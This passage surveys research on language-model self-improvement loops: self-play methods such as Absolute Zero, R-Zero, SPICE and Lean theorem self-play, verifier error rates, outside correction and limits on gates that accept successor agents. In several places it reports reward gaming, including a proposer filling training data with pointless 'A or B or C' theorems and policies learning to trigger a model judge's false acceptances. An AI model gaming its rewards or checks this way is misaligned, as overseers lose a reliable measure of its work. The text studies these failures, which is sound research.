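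No training text contained these proofs, and for 3-SAT, many published results assumed the opposite. AI systems built on language models can therefore use computation, without new observations of the world, to reach conclusions well beyond what people had written.

Anthropic disclosed that an internal Claude model found the core of its 3-SAT algorithm with no human input. Google DeepMind disclosed that a mathematician, Carlo Pagano, guided the team of AI agents that proved a case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in December. These disclosures describe how people used finished models and do not establish how much reinforcement learning contributed. It is plausible to infer that training on verifiable problems made the decisive difference, because such training is now standard and mathematics suits it unusually well, but better pretraining and far more computation per problem could also have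 contributed. To separate these causes, a laboratory would have to give the base model the same problem, tools and number of attempts, and see whether it ever found the proof.

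## Can a language model keep improving on tasks it sets itself?

In nearly all the training described so far, people chose the problems. A fixed list of questions is a dataset, and the model has nothing more to learn from it once it can reliably answer every question. Researchers have therefore tried letting the model write its own tasks. The early results were good, but in most of the longer runs published since, performance rose for several rounds and then declined.

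### A list of questions is a dataset too

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for training models without human-written questions. First, experts have to write and check the questions, and the effort may become unsustainable as models need harder ones. Second, if AI surpasses people, it may learn little from the questions people can think of. The second reason is speculative, but the first already affects ordinary training, since people have to replace questions that have become too easy for a model.

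Zhao and colleagues use comparison models trained on sets of 2,000 to 484,000 mathematics or programming problems that research groups had assembled. For longer tasks such as research reports, *SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) uses a set of about 9,000 prompts for comparison. AI companies publish much less about the tasks they build or buy, so these figures describe open research rather than the training of the strongest models.

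A task also needs a verifier. Engineers have to build one for each new video game or simulated office, but a programming language or proof checker can score any task in the right format. Much of the work on self-proposed tasks has therefore used programming and mathematics.

### A proposer and a solver

In Absolute Zero, a single language model plays two roles. As the proposer it invents tasks, and as the solver it attempts them. Each task involves a program, an input and an output. Suppose the program sorts a list and returns the second item, the input is 4, 9, 1 and the output is 4. The model can turn this into three kinds of exercise:

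- Deduction: given the program and the input, predict the output.
- Abduction: given the program and the output, find an input that produces it. The list 4, 0, 7 would also be correct.
- Induction: given a few inputs and outputs and a short description, write the program. Python then tests it on further pairs that the solver has not seen.

For deduction and abduction, the proposer writes only the program and the input, and Python computes the output. The system rejects a program that crashes, uses certain risky packages or gives different outputs on two runs. Python also checks the solver's answer, so the system does not rely on the model to judge correctness.

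The proposer's reward for a task is 1 − s, where s is the solver's success rate, or 0 if s is 0 or 1. With eight attempts per task, the reward is 0.875 if the solver succeeds once and 0.5 if it succeeds four times. The proposer's prompt also includes some of its earlier tasks and an instruction to write something different.

Zhao and colleagues supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and they say the model could have started without it. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in code improved its average score across programming and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4, compared with 48.6 for the best comparable model trained on human problems. Its mathematics average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although all the practice tasks were about programs.

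The gains depend heavily on the starting model. Qwen code models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points, but an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gained only 3.2, less than the 4.5 it gained from ordinary training on a human-made list. The Qwen models' pretraining included a lot of code and mathematics, so "zero data" describes only the reinforcement-learning stage. Zhao and colleagues also scored a single answer to each problem and, as in the studies of pass@k, such scores can't show whether the model solves problems that its base model never could.

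### Agreement in place of a checker

Python can't check the answer to a word problem that a model has just made up. R-Zero, which Chengsong Huang and colleagues introduced in August 2025, uses the solver's own answers instead. The solver answers each question several times, and the most common answer serves as the correct one. If p is the share of answers that agree with it, the proposer's reward is

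1 − 2|p − 1/2|

This is highest when exactly half the answers agree. It falls to zero when they all agree, because the solver presumably finds the question easy. The reward contains no information about the truth, as some possible results for eight answers make clear:

| The solver's eight answers | p | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 1 | 0 |
| All the same wrong answer | 1 | 0 |
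| Four correct, four different wrong answers | 0.5 | 1 |
| Four the same wrong answer, three correct, one other | 0.5 | 1 |
| Two the same, six all different, because the question makes no sense | 0.25 | 0.5 |

A question that the solver consistently gets wrong would be very useful to a teacher, but the proposer gets no reward for it. In the fourth case, the proposer gets the full reward and the solver then trains towards the wrong answer. The reward also depends only on difficulty. A proposer can make a question harder by requiring a new idea or by adding clutter, and either can bring agreement to one half.

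R-Zero partly protects against repetition by grouping questions with similar wording and penalizing larger groups more heavily. But it measures similarity by shared runs of words, so the same mathematical problem in new wording may count as different.

*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that R-Zero's performance began to fall after three or four rounds, while the accuracy of its majority answers dropped from 79% to 63%. The paper also compares proposer rewards within its own training method, which takes the correct answers from documents. A 4-billion-parameter model averaged 40.7 across mathematics and general reasoning with Absolute Zero's reward, 43.6 with R-Zero's, and 44.9 with a reward based on the variance of the solver's results, which, like R-Zero's, peaks at a 50% success rate. Favoring tasks the solver gets right half the time thus worked better than favoring the hardest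 tasks it can occasionally solve, as Absolute Zero's reward does.

### Six methods over fifteen rounds

Most papers on self-play report only a few rounds. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran six methods for 15 rounds each on Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model.

| Method | What the model trains on | Best accuracy (round) | Accuracy after round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
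| Bare loop | Its own output, with no selection | 43.0% (4) | 28.9% |
| STaR | Its own reasoning, where the answer was right | 45.4% (9) | 36.4% |
| SPIN | Preferences between human answers and its own | 47.6% (7) | 37.4% |
| Absolute Zero | Its own program tasks, checked by Python | 48.3% (9) | 41.6% |
| R-Zero | Its own questions, with majority answers | 48.7% (9) | 44.3% |
| R-Diverse | Its own questions, with a penalty for lack of variety | 49.9% (8) | 45.5% |

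The run in the first row, which peaks at round 4, is presented as R-Zero in Wang and colleagues' main text, but their appendix identifies it as a simpler loop of their own. That loop does not select questions or shape rewards, and it checks answers against the true ones. The run labelled R-Zero in their final comparison peaked at round 9 and had lost 4.4 points by round 15. The accuracies are well below those in the paper's main results, where the untrained model already scores 68% on a standard set of competition problems, so the shape of the curves is more informative than their height.

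Every method declined, including Absolute Zero, which lost 6.7 points even though Python determined the correct answers, so wrong labels can't fully explain the declines. If the appendix describes the bare loop correctly, wrong labels don't explain its decline either. That loop clearly lost variety. At its peak, the model solved 75.4% of 500 held-out problems at least once in eight attempts. After round 15, it solved 55.6%, and the average number of different correct solutions it found per problem had fallen from 2.6 to 1.4.

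### A warning before the decline

Wang and colleagues looked for a way to predict the decline without a test set. Common indicators, such as the variance of the rewards and the variety of the wording, fluctuated but did not clearly predict it. They propose measuring how much each round's data differs from the previous round's, a measure they call learnable information gain.

After each round, they train a small language model with 160 million parameters on that round's questions and answers. This model then reads the next round's data. Let ℓ(D) be its average loss per token on a dataset D. The gain in round t is

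C_t = ℓ(D_t) − ℓ(D_{t−1})

where D_t is the new data and D_{t−1} is the data the small model trained on. If the average loss is 1.2 on the old round and 1.5 on the new one, the gain is 0.3. If the two rounds contain the same kind of text, the gain is zero.

When the small model fits the old round perfectly, the gain splits into two parts:

C_t = KL(p_t‖p_{t−1}) + H(p_t) − H(p_{t−1})

Here p_t is the distribution of texts in round t, and all quantities are averages per token. The KL divergence measures how far the data has moved, and the difference in entropy measures whether it has become more or less varied. A loop whose data is becoming less varied can therefore have zero or negative gain even though the data is still changing.

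In all six runs, the gain fell below a tenth of its first-round value one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping once it had stayed that low for two rounds gave an average accuracy of 46.3%, compared with 39.0% after the full 15 rounds and 47.2% at the best point in hindsight. Stopping after two rounds without improvement on an ordinary held-out test did slightly better, at 47.0%. The new measure's main advantage is that it doesn't require problems with known answers, which a system working in an unfamiliar field might not have.

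The measure captures less than its name suggests. The gain is high whenever the new data is hard to predict from the old, so random strings would also produce a high gain. Unlike epiplexity, the measure is not designed to separate structure from randomness. It was a good warning sign here because the loops were becoming repetitive, but it might give no warning if a proposer kept inventing new kinds of useless problems.

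Stopping a loop at the right time does not let the model keep improving. Wang and colleagues combined well-timed stopping with giving more weight to novel examples, which raised the average on seven mathematics benchmarks by 3.4 points. Stopping accounted for 2.3 of those points. To improve the model further, they selected problems resembling the model's failures from existing public collections and gained another 2.1 points.

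### Theorems that are hard for the wrong reasons

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran self-play for 200 rounds on theorems in Lean, where a proof checker rules out wrong answers. Without supervision, the proposer, which sets the problems, drifted towards pointlessly complex theorems.

The researchers began with 3,323 target theorems, mostly from NuminaMath, a public collection of 860,000 competition problems, which software translated into Lean. They removed theorems that existing provers could easily prove. Because translation can turn a true statement into a false one, they also removed theorems that a prover could disprove or that GPT-5 mini classified as unprovable. The model for every role started as DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a 7-billion-parameter model already trained to write Lean proofs.

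In each round, the proposer takes each unsolved target and writes a simpler theorem that should help the solver prove it. The solver makes eight attempts at each target and each new theorem, and Lean checks the proofs. The solver then trains on the correct proofs of problems it solves at most half the time. Like the easier variants that AlphaProof practised on, the simpler theorems give the solver something to learn from when it never proves the target.

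The proposer's reward is the product of two numbers. One is 1 − s, where s is the solver's success rate on the new theorem, with no reward for theorems that are impossible or among the easiest 30%. The other comes from a third role, the Guide, played by a frozen copy of the starting model. The Guide rates each theorem's relevance to its target from 0 to 5, the complexity of its conclusion from 0 to 4, and whether it has redundant assumptions (1) or not (0). The score is

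relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

with a minimum of zero, and any theorem with a complexity of 3 or 4 scores zero outright. A theorem with a relevance of 4, a complexity of 1 and no redundant assumptions scores 6. If the solver proves it in two of eight attempts, the proposer's reward is 0.75 × 6, or 4.5, before rescaling.

When Bailey and colleagues removed the Guide, the proposer began to write theorems whose conclusions were long chains of alternatives, such as "A or B or C or D". Such a theorem is true if any one of its parts is, so the solver has to search for a part it can prove. This makes the theorem moderately hard, which earns the proposer a high reward based on the solver's success rate, but it teaches the solver little about the target. More than 80% of the new theorems eventually had this form, compared with fewer than 10% of the targets, and their conclusions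 were nearly ten times as long. The solver had more provable theorems to practise on than with the Guide, but it proved fewer targets.

| Version | Result on the 3,323 targets |
|---|---|
| Full method | Estimated ceiling of 67.1% |
| No Guide | Estimated ceiling of 65.5% |
| Proposer frozen at the start | Worse than without the Guide, but better than ordinary reinforcement learning |
| No Guide, and proposer not shown the targets | No better than ordinary reinforcement learning |

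The estimated ceilings have an uncertainty of about 1.1 points, so the 1.6-point gap between the first two rows is modest, although the full method was ahead throughout training. Removing the targets as well eliminated the whole benefit of self-play, so knowing which theorems to work towards seems to have mattered more than having a judge of quality. The frozen proposer failed because the solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem it could write and ran out of useful practice. A fixed model also wrote AlphaProof's variants, though only for a few days at a time.

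After 200 rounds of self-play, the 7-billion-parameter model had proved more of the target theorems than DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter prover did with four attempts at each. This comparison favors the smaller model, which had made about 1,600 attempts at each target during training. A more informative comparison is with ordinary reinforcement learning, which left 1,346 of the targets unsolved after 4 million attempts. Self-play solved nearly 10% of those in 8 million attempts. Although self-play had twice as many attempts, ordinary reinforcement learning was close to levelling off, and self-play passed that method's estimated ceiling in fewer than 80 rounds.

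The cumulative count of proved theorems can't go down, so it would hide a decline like the one Wang and colleagues observed. But the solver's success rate within eight attempts also rose steadily, which suggests that it was not forgetting. The 67.1% ceiling comes from fitting the same S-shaped curve that Khatri and colleagues used. Some of the remaining third may be false statements that the filters missed. Bailey and colleagues doubt that a frozen Guide would be enough for the hardest problems, because what counts as a useful stepping stone changes as the solver improves.

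### Larger models and outside documents

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* that better rewards will not keep a closed loop improving, because such a loop can make what the model already knows more usable but cannot add to it. They want the proposer and the judge to improve along with the solver, the model to grow during training, and the system to look for new information.

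The argument for growing the model is that a network of fixed size can hold only so much, so richer tasks require more parameters or more time to think about each answer. Larger Absolute Zero models gained more, which is consistent with this argument, but each model's size stayed fixed throughout training. In small experiments, Liu, Qi and colleagues used epiplexity to measure how much structure a solver extracted from self-made programming tasks. Epiplexity first rose with the solver's size and then fell, which they think happened because the largest models memorised the data instead of learning its patterns. During self-play, epiplexity rose and fell with no steady increase. The experiments show a problem with existing self-play loops, but they don't test whether a growing model would solve it.

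Researchers have tested the use of outside information more extensively. In SPICE, the proposer reads a passage from a collection of 20,000 web documents and writes a question with an answer based on it. The solver has to answer without seeing the passage. This removes the main defect of R-Zero's reward, since the success rate now measures agreement with a document rather than agreement among the solver's own answers. It also gives the proposer information the solver lacks. Early in training, the proposer read a passage on the sizes and distances of the Sun and Moon and asked for the Moon's diameter. Later, given the same passage, it described an alien moon that causes perfect eclipses and asked how far away the star was, which takes several steps to work out.

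SPICE raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base from 35.8 to 44.9. In the same tests, R-Zero reached 39.5, Absolute Zero reached 40.7, and a solver that practised on questions from a fixed model eight times its size reached 43.0. To isolate the effect of the documents, Liu, Jin and colleagues tested their method with them, scoring 43.9, and without them, scoring 40.7. By this comparison, self-play alone added about five points and the documents about three more.

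SCOPE extends the approach to tasks with no single right answer, such as writing a report or a plan. The proposer starts from a Wikipedia article, and the solver can search for information before it writes. A frozen copy of the starting model reads the article, lists criteria and checks how many the solver's text meets. *Dr. Zero (2026)* uses a similar proposer and solver for search agents, but its questions have short answers that a program can check.

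Kwan and colleagues tested SCOPE on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Average scores on eight benchmarks rose by 5.4 to 10.4 points, about as much as with the 9,000 human-curated prompts. The proposer had to keep learning. When the researchers froze it after the first round, Qwen3-8B gained 0.8 points over the next two rounds instead of 3.4, because the tasks became too easy. The researchers also needed checks that each task was about its article, and a penalty for long answers. Removing either one left Qwen3-8B worse than it started.

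But these runs lasted only three rounds, and the methods in the 15-round comparison were still improving at round three. Gains were already shrinking for two of the three models. OLMo-3-7B, for example, gained 5.1 points in the first round, 2.1 in the second and 0.6 in the third.

Liu, Qi and colleagues object that a fixed collection of documents only postpones the problem, because the loop ends up training repeatedly on the same material. SPICE's run was too short to test this, since it drew 128 documents at each of 640 steps and so used each document only about four times on average. The eclipse example also shows that one passage can support increasingly hard questions. Liu, Qi and colleagues would prefer a proposer that identifies where the solver fails, searches for relevant material and builds tasks around what it finds. Nobody has yet shown such a system improving over a long run.

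### Whether these loops still depend on a dataset

SCOPE draws its tasks from Wikipedia, a very large body of human writing. Kwan and colleagues call it "data-free" in the sense that it uses no human-curated prompts and no grades from a stronger model. The five methods depend on people to different degrees, even leaving aside the text used to train their base models.

| Method | Human material used in self-play | What decides whether an answer is good |
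|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | One trivial program, which is optional | Python |
| R-Zero | None beyond the instructions | The solver's majority answer |
| Self-play with a Guide | 3,323 target theorems and a scoring guide | Lean |
| SPICE | 20,000 documents | An answer taken from the document |
| SCOPE | Wikipedia | Criteria that a frozen model writes from the article |

People also contributed to the Guide in ways the table does not fully show, so its judgement of a good theorem is partly the researchers' own. Bailey and colleagues watched a long trial run, looked for flaws in the theorems and revised the Guide's instructions to penalise them. They then used 2,048 examples from GPT-4.1 mini to train the Guide to format its scores correctly.

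In the published long runs, the two methods that use the least outside input, Absolute Zero and R-Zero, both peaked and then declined, while the one with outside targets kept improving for 200 rounds. This suggests that outside input may help sustain improvement, but the runs used different models and tasks, and the amount of training per round differed. A fair test would use the same model, checker and amount of computation, and vary only the outside input.

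The imports also limit the loop to different degrees. Documents supply facts, but they cap what the solver can learn about the world, much as recordings do for an agent in a learned simulator, and a base model has probably read many of them already. A target theorem supplies a goal but not the proof. To prove it, the solver can go far beyond anything in the list, as recent proofs of famous conjectures have done, and the list becomes a limit only when the model has proved everything on it. Extending such a list takes much less human work than writing solutions. When Bailey and colleagues instead let the proposer choose its own subjects, it produced many difficult theorems that didn't help prove the ones they wanted.

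## What keeps a self-improvement loop stable?

The self-play loop that lasted longest in the published runs had a proof checker and a list of target theorems, neither of which the model could change. In *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, Schaul (2024) argued that any such loop needs feedback, coverage and scale to keep improving. Later work gives a better idea of how much of each it needs.

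### Three conditions

Schaul imagines an agent inside a sealed system. An observer outside judges how well the agent performs but can't send anything in, so the agent has to learn from a substitute inside the system, such as a reward function. Unlike a closed loop as defined here, the sealed system may contain an independent check, such as a proof checker. Schaul's conditions are:

- Feedback: the internal score must carry enough information and agree with what the observer wants, and it must go on agreeing as the agent changes.
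- Coverage: the agent produces its own data, so it must keep producing experience of everything the observer cares about.
- Scale: the agent needs enough memory and computing power.

In his hypothetical example, the observer wants a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The agent earns a point for each new proof of a statement in a fixed collection, provided a proof checker accepts it. The agent can also state and prove its own lemmas, and over time it builds up reusable ones until proving the hypothesis becomes feasible.

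In the abstract, Schaul presents the three conditions as sufficient, meaning that an agent that meets them all can master any skill. A later heading also lists them as necessary, meaning that a loop that lacks any one of them will fail. Sufficiency is hard to test because anyone can blame a failure on feedback that was too uninformative or coverage that was too narrow. It helps to put numbers on the conditions, starting with feedback.

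### How accurate a verifier has to be

Suppose a verifier accepts right answers at rate a and wrong answers at rate b, regardless of what else the answers contain. A share p of the policy's answers is right. A simple learning rule multiplies the probability of each accepted answer by 1 + ε, where ε is small, and then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. On average, the share of right answers becomes

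p(1 + εa) / (1 + ε(ap + b(1 − p)))

Subtracting p and ignoring terms in ε² gives the change in one step:

ε(a − b) p(1 − p)

The policy improves on average when the verifier accepts right answers at a higher rate (a) than wrong ones (b). If the rates are equal, the share of right answers, p, stays the same on average, and if b is greater, the policy gets worse. If 20% of answers are right, the step size ε is 0.1, and the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, p rises by 0.8 percentage points in a step, compared with 1.6 for a perfect verifier. The log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), rise by ε(a − b) at every step, so training with this verifier takes twice as long as with a perfect one but reaches the same accuracy.

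Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the corresponding equation for GRPO, in which p changes in proportion to

(a − b) p²(1 − p)² / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The extra factor of p(1 − p) appears because GRPO adjusts the network's parameters, and these have little effect on a probability that is already close to 0 or 1. The sign of a − b still decides the direction. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python with simulated verifier errors. Its accuracy on unseen problems rose when a was greater than b and fell when b was greater.

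False acceptances slow training more than false rejections when right answers are rare, and less when they are common. Suppose one verifier accepts every right answer and 30% of wrong ones, while another accepts 70% of right answers and no wrong ones, so that a − b is 0.7 for both. When only 1% of answers are right, the formula gives learning more than five times as fast with the second verifier, because GRPO gives rare successes a lot of weight. When 99% are right, the first verifier has the same advantage. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on verifier errors, finds that false acceptances do more harm than false rejections at the same a − b. One reason may be that training on hard problems starts with few right answers.

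### Training on unreliable rewards

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) added errors to the rewards while training Qwen3 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on 374 short Python problems. They then scored the model on 90 other problems using error-free tests.

| Source of the training reward | Best average test score |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.487 |
| Unit tests without errors | 0.900 |
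| Unit tests, with all results reversed for 10% of groups of rollouts | 0.891 |
| Unit tests, with 10% of individual results reversed | 0.854 |
| A 30-billion-parameter model that predicts the test results | 0.871 |
| A 4-billion-parameter model that predicts the test results | 0.704 |

Reversing all the results for some groups lowered the model's score by less than one point at error rates up to 20% and by two points at 30%, averaged over two late evaluations. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty, since the 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. At error rates of 40% and above, the model lost much more.

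This tolerance arises because GRPO compares each program with its group's average, so reversing every reward in a group flips the sign of each program's weight in the update without changing its size. If this happens with probability x, the average weight is 1 − 2x times the correct one, which keeps the correct sign until x reaches 50%. Reversing individual test results can instead scramble the ranking within a group, which may be why it did more harm, though most of these comparisons rest on one or two runs.

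Both model judges accepted more than 90% of the test results that were really passes, but more of the smaller judge's acceptances were wrong. The policy trained by the smaller judge peaked early and then got worse, while that judge's scores for it kept rising. The equation assumes that errors don't depend on what an answer contains, but a model judge's errors usually do. According to *Checking the Checkers*, random errors mostly delay learning, whereas false acceptances that the policy can learn to trigger lead to a plateau or collapse. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports that the damage is smaller when the trigger works only some of the time.

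One result challenges the view that feedback must be informative. According to Plesner and colleagues, Rulin Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that Qwen models could learn mathematics from incorrect rewards, and Yuxuan Zhu and Daniel Kang replied in 2026 that noisy rewards do hurt learning. If the first result holds, training may sometimes bring out a habit the model already has, even if the reward doesn't identify right answers. That could produce an early gain, but it gives no reason to expect continued improvement.

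### The gap between checking and answering

In a closed loop, the model has to check its own answers. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied loops in which a model rates its outputs, uses the ratings to filter or reweight them, and trains on the result. It found that improvement depends largely on the generation-verification gap, which is roughly how much better the model is at recognising good answers than at producing them. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) defines the gap more precisely. A verifier picks one of n answers to each question, and the gap is positive if the chosen answers are right more often than single answers are.

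In that paper, the verifier is a majority vote. Suppose a model answers ten yes-or-no questions many times each. It is right 60% of the time on seven of them and 40% of the time on the other three, so its overall accuracy is 54%. The majority answer is right on seven questions, or 70%, which makes the gap 16 points. If the model trains until it always gives the majority answer, its accuracy rises to 70% and the gap disappears. All its answers to a question now agree, so further voting adds no training signal. The model also gets the other three questions wrong every time, though it used to get them right 40% of the time.

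With a perfect verifier, the accuracy of the chosen answers is pass@n, because the verifier finds a right answer whenever any of the n attempts is right. The gap is then pass@n minus pass@1. In the training run by Yue and colleagues described earlier, the gap at 256 attempts on test problems shrank from 59 points to 36, because pass@1 rose and pass@256 fell. Even a perfect verifier can't prevent the gap from closing if the policy stops producing new right answers.

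Whether a loop can continue depends on whether checking improves along with answering. Let S be the accuracy of single answers and V the accuracy of the verifier's choices, and suppose each round closes a fixed fraction of the gap V − S. If V doesn't change, S approaches it and the gains stop. Suppose instead that each point added to S raises V by c points, where c is less than 1. The total gain is then

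(V₀ − S₀) / (1 − c)

where V₀ and S₀ are the starting values. A gap of 10 points produces a gain of 10 points if c is 0 and 20 points if c is 0.5. If c is 1, the gap stays open until accuracy reaches its maximum.

Song and colleagues found that a version of the gap grows steadily with pretraining compute. This suggests that larger models have more room for self-improvement, but the study compared different models, so it doesn't show how the gap changes as one model trains itself. Researchers have also begun to train the verifier. In their survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) ask whether training the verifier escapes the circularity or only moves it, and call that the most consequential open question in research on self-generated rewards.

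### How much outside correction is enough

Outside correction can remove errors that a model can't detect in itself. Zenil and colleagues calculate how much of it a simple loop needs. Let P be the correct distribution of outputs and Q the model's. In round s, a share αₛ of the training data comes from P and the rest from the model, so the new model is

αₛP + (1 − αₛ)Q

The difference between the model and P shrinks by a factor of 1 − αₛ. After t rounds, the part of the original error that remains is the product

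(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) … (1 − αₜ)

Suppose the outside share is 1/(s + 1), which means half the data in the first round, a third in the second and a quarter in the third. The product is then

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × t/(t + 1) = 1/(t + 1)

The error disappears in the long run even though the outside share also shrinks towards zero. Now suppose the share is 1/(s + 1)², so that it starts at a quarter, then a ninth, then a sixteenth. Each factor equals s(s + 2)/(s + 1)², and after cancellation the product is

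(t + 2) / (2(t + 1))

This approaches one half, so half of the original error never goes away. As long as no share equals 1, the error disappears only if the shares sum to infinity. The first series does so, very slowly, while the second sums to about 0.64.

The first schedule needs surprisingly little outside data. It takes 99 rounds to reduce the error to 1% of its original size. With 1,000 examples in each round, about 4,200 of the 99,000 examples come from outside. Chen and colleagues cite Zenil's earlier claim that a loop degenerates if its share of outside examples shrinks towards zero. The new paper corrects that claim.

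But the calculation covers only an error that is there at the start. Suppose each round also adds a new error of size d, always in the same direction, before the correction. Under the first schedule, the error after t rounds is

e₀/(t + 1) + dt/2

where e₀ is the original error. The first term disappears, but the second grows without limit. A constant outside share of 10% would instead hold the accumulated error at 9d. A loop that keeps making the same kind of mistake therefore needs correction that doesn't fade away.

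Real loops also train on finite samples, which adds random errors. Zenil and colleagues show that the correction still works in a simple model if the samples grow fast enough for these errors to become small relative to it. Their formula doesn't cover a proof checker or an experiment that rejects a false idea, because neither is a share of the training data. Chen and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet established how little outside grounding a practical system needs.

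### A ranking of verifiers

Chen and colleagues collected 1,250 papers on self-improving AI, three-quarters of them from 2026, and ranked the signals that such systems use.

| Rank | Signal | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Formal verifiers, such as proof checkers | Work only for formal statements |
| 2 | Results of running something, such as tests and benchmarks | A wrong program can pass an incomplete test |
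| 3 | Learned judges, such as reward models | Limited by the judge's own competence |
| 4 | The model's own confidence or agreement with itself | Easiest for the model to game |

Systems with higher-ranked signals have reportedly shown stronger self-improvement. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's algorithm-discovery systems, score each candidate program automatically, and their signals belong to the top two ranks. At the low end of the ranking, researchers have largely given up asking language models to correct their reasoning without outside help, because experiments showed that this often failed.

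The most direct evidence in the survey comes from a study called the Mirror Loop, in which models from three companies criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds on four kinds of task. The amount of new information per revision fell by 55%, and the models increasingly reworded what they already had. A single outside check in the third round made the revisions substantial again. The experiment measured how much the answers changed, not how much they improved, and a model with a good answer should also stop changing it.

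Chen and colleagues call the ranking "a qualitative pattern" and not a measured law. The pattern is hard to interpret because the tasks differ along with the verifiers. Formal verifiers exist mainly in mathematics and programming, where language models are already strong and practice problems are easy to get. A fair test would train the same model on the same tasks with each kind of signal. Plesner and colleagues did this on a small scale. Their two model judges, both in the third rank, differed from each other far more than the better one differed from real tests, so a verifier's quality can matter more than its type.

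A high rank also doesn't indicate whether the goal is worthwhile. In the self-play experiments by Bailey and colleagues, Lean never accepted a false proof, but without guidance the proposer filled the training data with pointless theorems.

### Can a test recognise every improvement?

A loop may also need a gate, a procedure that compares the current agent with a proposed successor and decides whether to switch. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) treat agents as programs and prove that, in general, no automatic gate can always reach a decision while accepting every improvement and rejecting everything else.

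Suppose a gate could always correctly decide whether a proposed successor improves on the current agent. Let a program score 1 if it stops and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise, and let the current agent be a program that outputs 0. Now take a successor that runs the gate on the proposal to adopt it, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts and 1 if the gate rejects. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result about programs that refer to their own code, guarantees that such a successor exists. If the gate accepts, the successor scores 0, which is no better than the current agent. If the gate rejects, the successor scores 1, so the gate has rejected an improvement.

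Adding randomness to a gate doesn't avoid the theorem. If a gate tossed coins and made a mistake at most a third of the time, a deterministic program could work through all the possible coin tosses and always give the right answer, which the theorem rules out. Keeping the gate's code secret makes it harder to write a successor that the gate misjudges, but such a successor still exists. The theorem doesn't cover gates that consult a person.

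A gate that decides whether to accept a successor can block every worse one by rejecting everything, or admit every better one by accepting everything. Requiring a formal proof that the successor is better is more useful, but Moser and colleagues show that such a gate must miss infinitely many real improvements.

Limiting time and the number of candidates restores the guarantee. If the score counts only what a program does within T steps, the gate can run every candidate for T steps and compare the results. The impossibility proof no longer works because the successor would have to run the gate, which takes more than T steps. Real training loops have time limits, so the theorem rules out less for them than it seems to.

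However, the restored guarantee covers only the time-limited score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that raises this score while the agent gets worse. In a ten-task example, the first agent can solve every task, but too slowly to meet the time limit, so it scores 0. Each update makes the agent fast at one task and unable to do another. After five updates, the score the gate checks has risen from 0 to 5, but the number of tasks the agent can solve with enough time has fallen from 10 to 5. None of the updates is an attempt to deceive the gate. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

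### Finding something to reward

Coverage is a separate condition from accurate feedback, because even a perfect verifier can't help a policy that never produces a right answer. Schaul points out that even if feedback never ranks a worse behaviour above a better one, the agent may not find the better one.

*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) distinguishes how quickly a search finds a program from which programs it can reach, using a small experiment without neural networks. The programs combine eight true-or-false inputs through seven operations, each of which can be AND, OR or XOR, giving 3⁷ = 2,187 possible programs. One search method tries them in order and learns only whether each is correct. The other also receives an input on which the failed program gave the wrong output, and skips later programs that fail on the same input. The first method needed 1,094 checks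 on average and the second about 10, but either could find any of the 2,187 programs. When Lu allowed changes to only four of the operations, the search could reach only 81 programs, whatever the feedback.

More informative feedback can make an agent learn much faster without expanding what it can eventually learn. To expand that, the agent needs new actions, tools or tasks. Schaul suggests that it could get them from many language games, by which he means written interactions with fixed rules and a score at the end, such as debates or negotiations. A reliable score is easier to design for one narrow game than for everything an agent might do, and the agent could eventually write new games itself.

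The loop still needs a way to decide which games are worth playing. Schaul thinks this is easier than judging every answer, because one can see what the agent has learned from a game before deciding whether to keep it. But he acknowledges that an agent that both writes and chooses its games has no well-defined feedback for those choices, and that measures such as learning progress may not be enough.

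### Capacity and limited evidence

Schaul sets the third condition aside on the grounds that a shortage of computing power may be temporary. Endless improvement in a world of unknown facts does require capacity, since a network with a fixed number of parameters can hold only a limited amount of information. But extra capacity also makes it easier for an agent to mistake luck for progress.

Suppose an agent's true accuracy is 50%, and it tries 1,000 changes that make no difference, testing each on a different set of 100 questions. Chance typically moves each score by about 5 points, and the best of the 1,000 will probably score around 66%. If the agent adopts that change, it will appear to have improved by about 16 points, although its true accuracy is still 50%.

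Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, study agents that can change their own design. They measure the flexibility of the set of all predictors an agent could reach through its own changes by the set's VC dimension, the largest number of examples that it can label in every possible way. They prove that a finite sample can guarantee good learning, whatever the distribution of the data, if and only if the VC dimension is finite. One of their examples is an agent that fits curves and adds a term to its formula whenever this increases its internal score. Without a cap, these additions eventually make the agent flexible enough to fit anything, including noise.

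One proposed safeguard is to accept a change only if it passes two tests. First, it must improve the score on separate validation data by more than 2ε + τ, where ε is a likely upper limit on the error in the validation scores and τ is the smallest real gain worth having. Second, the new design must belong to a set, chosen in advance, whose VC dimension is at most K. With high probability, every accepted change then lowers the true error rate by at least τ.

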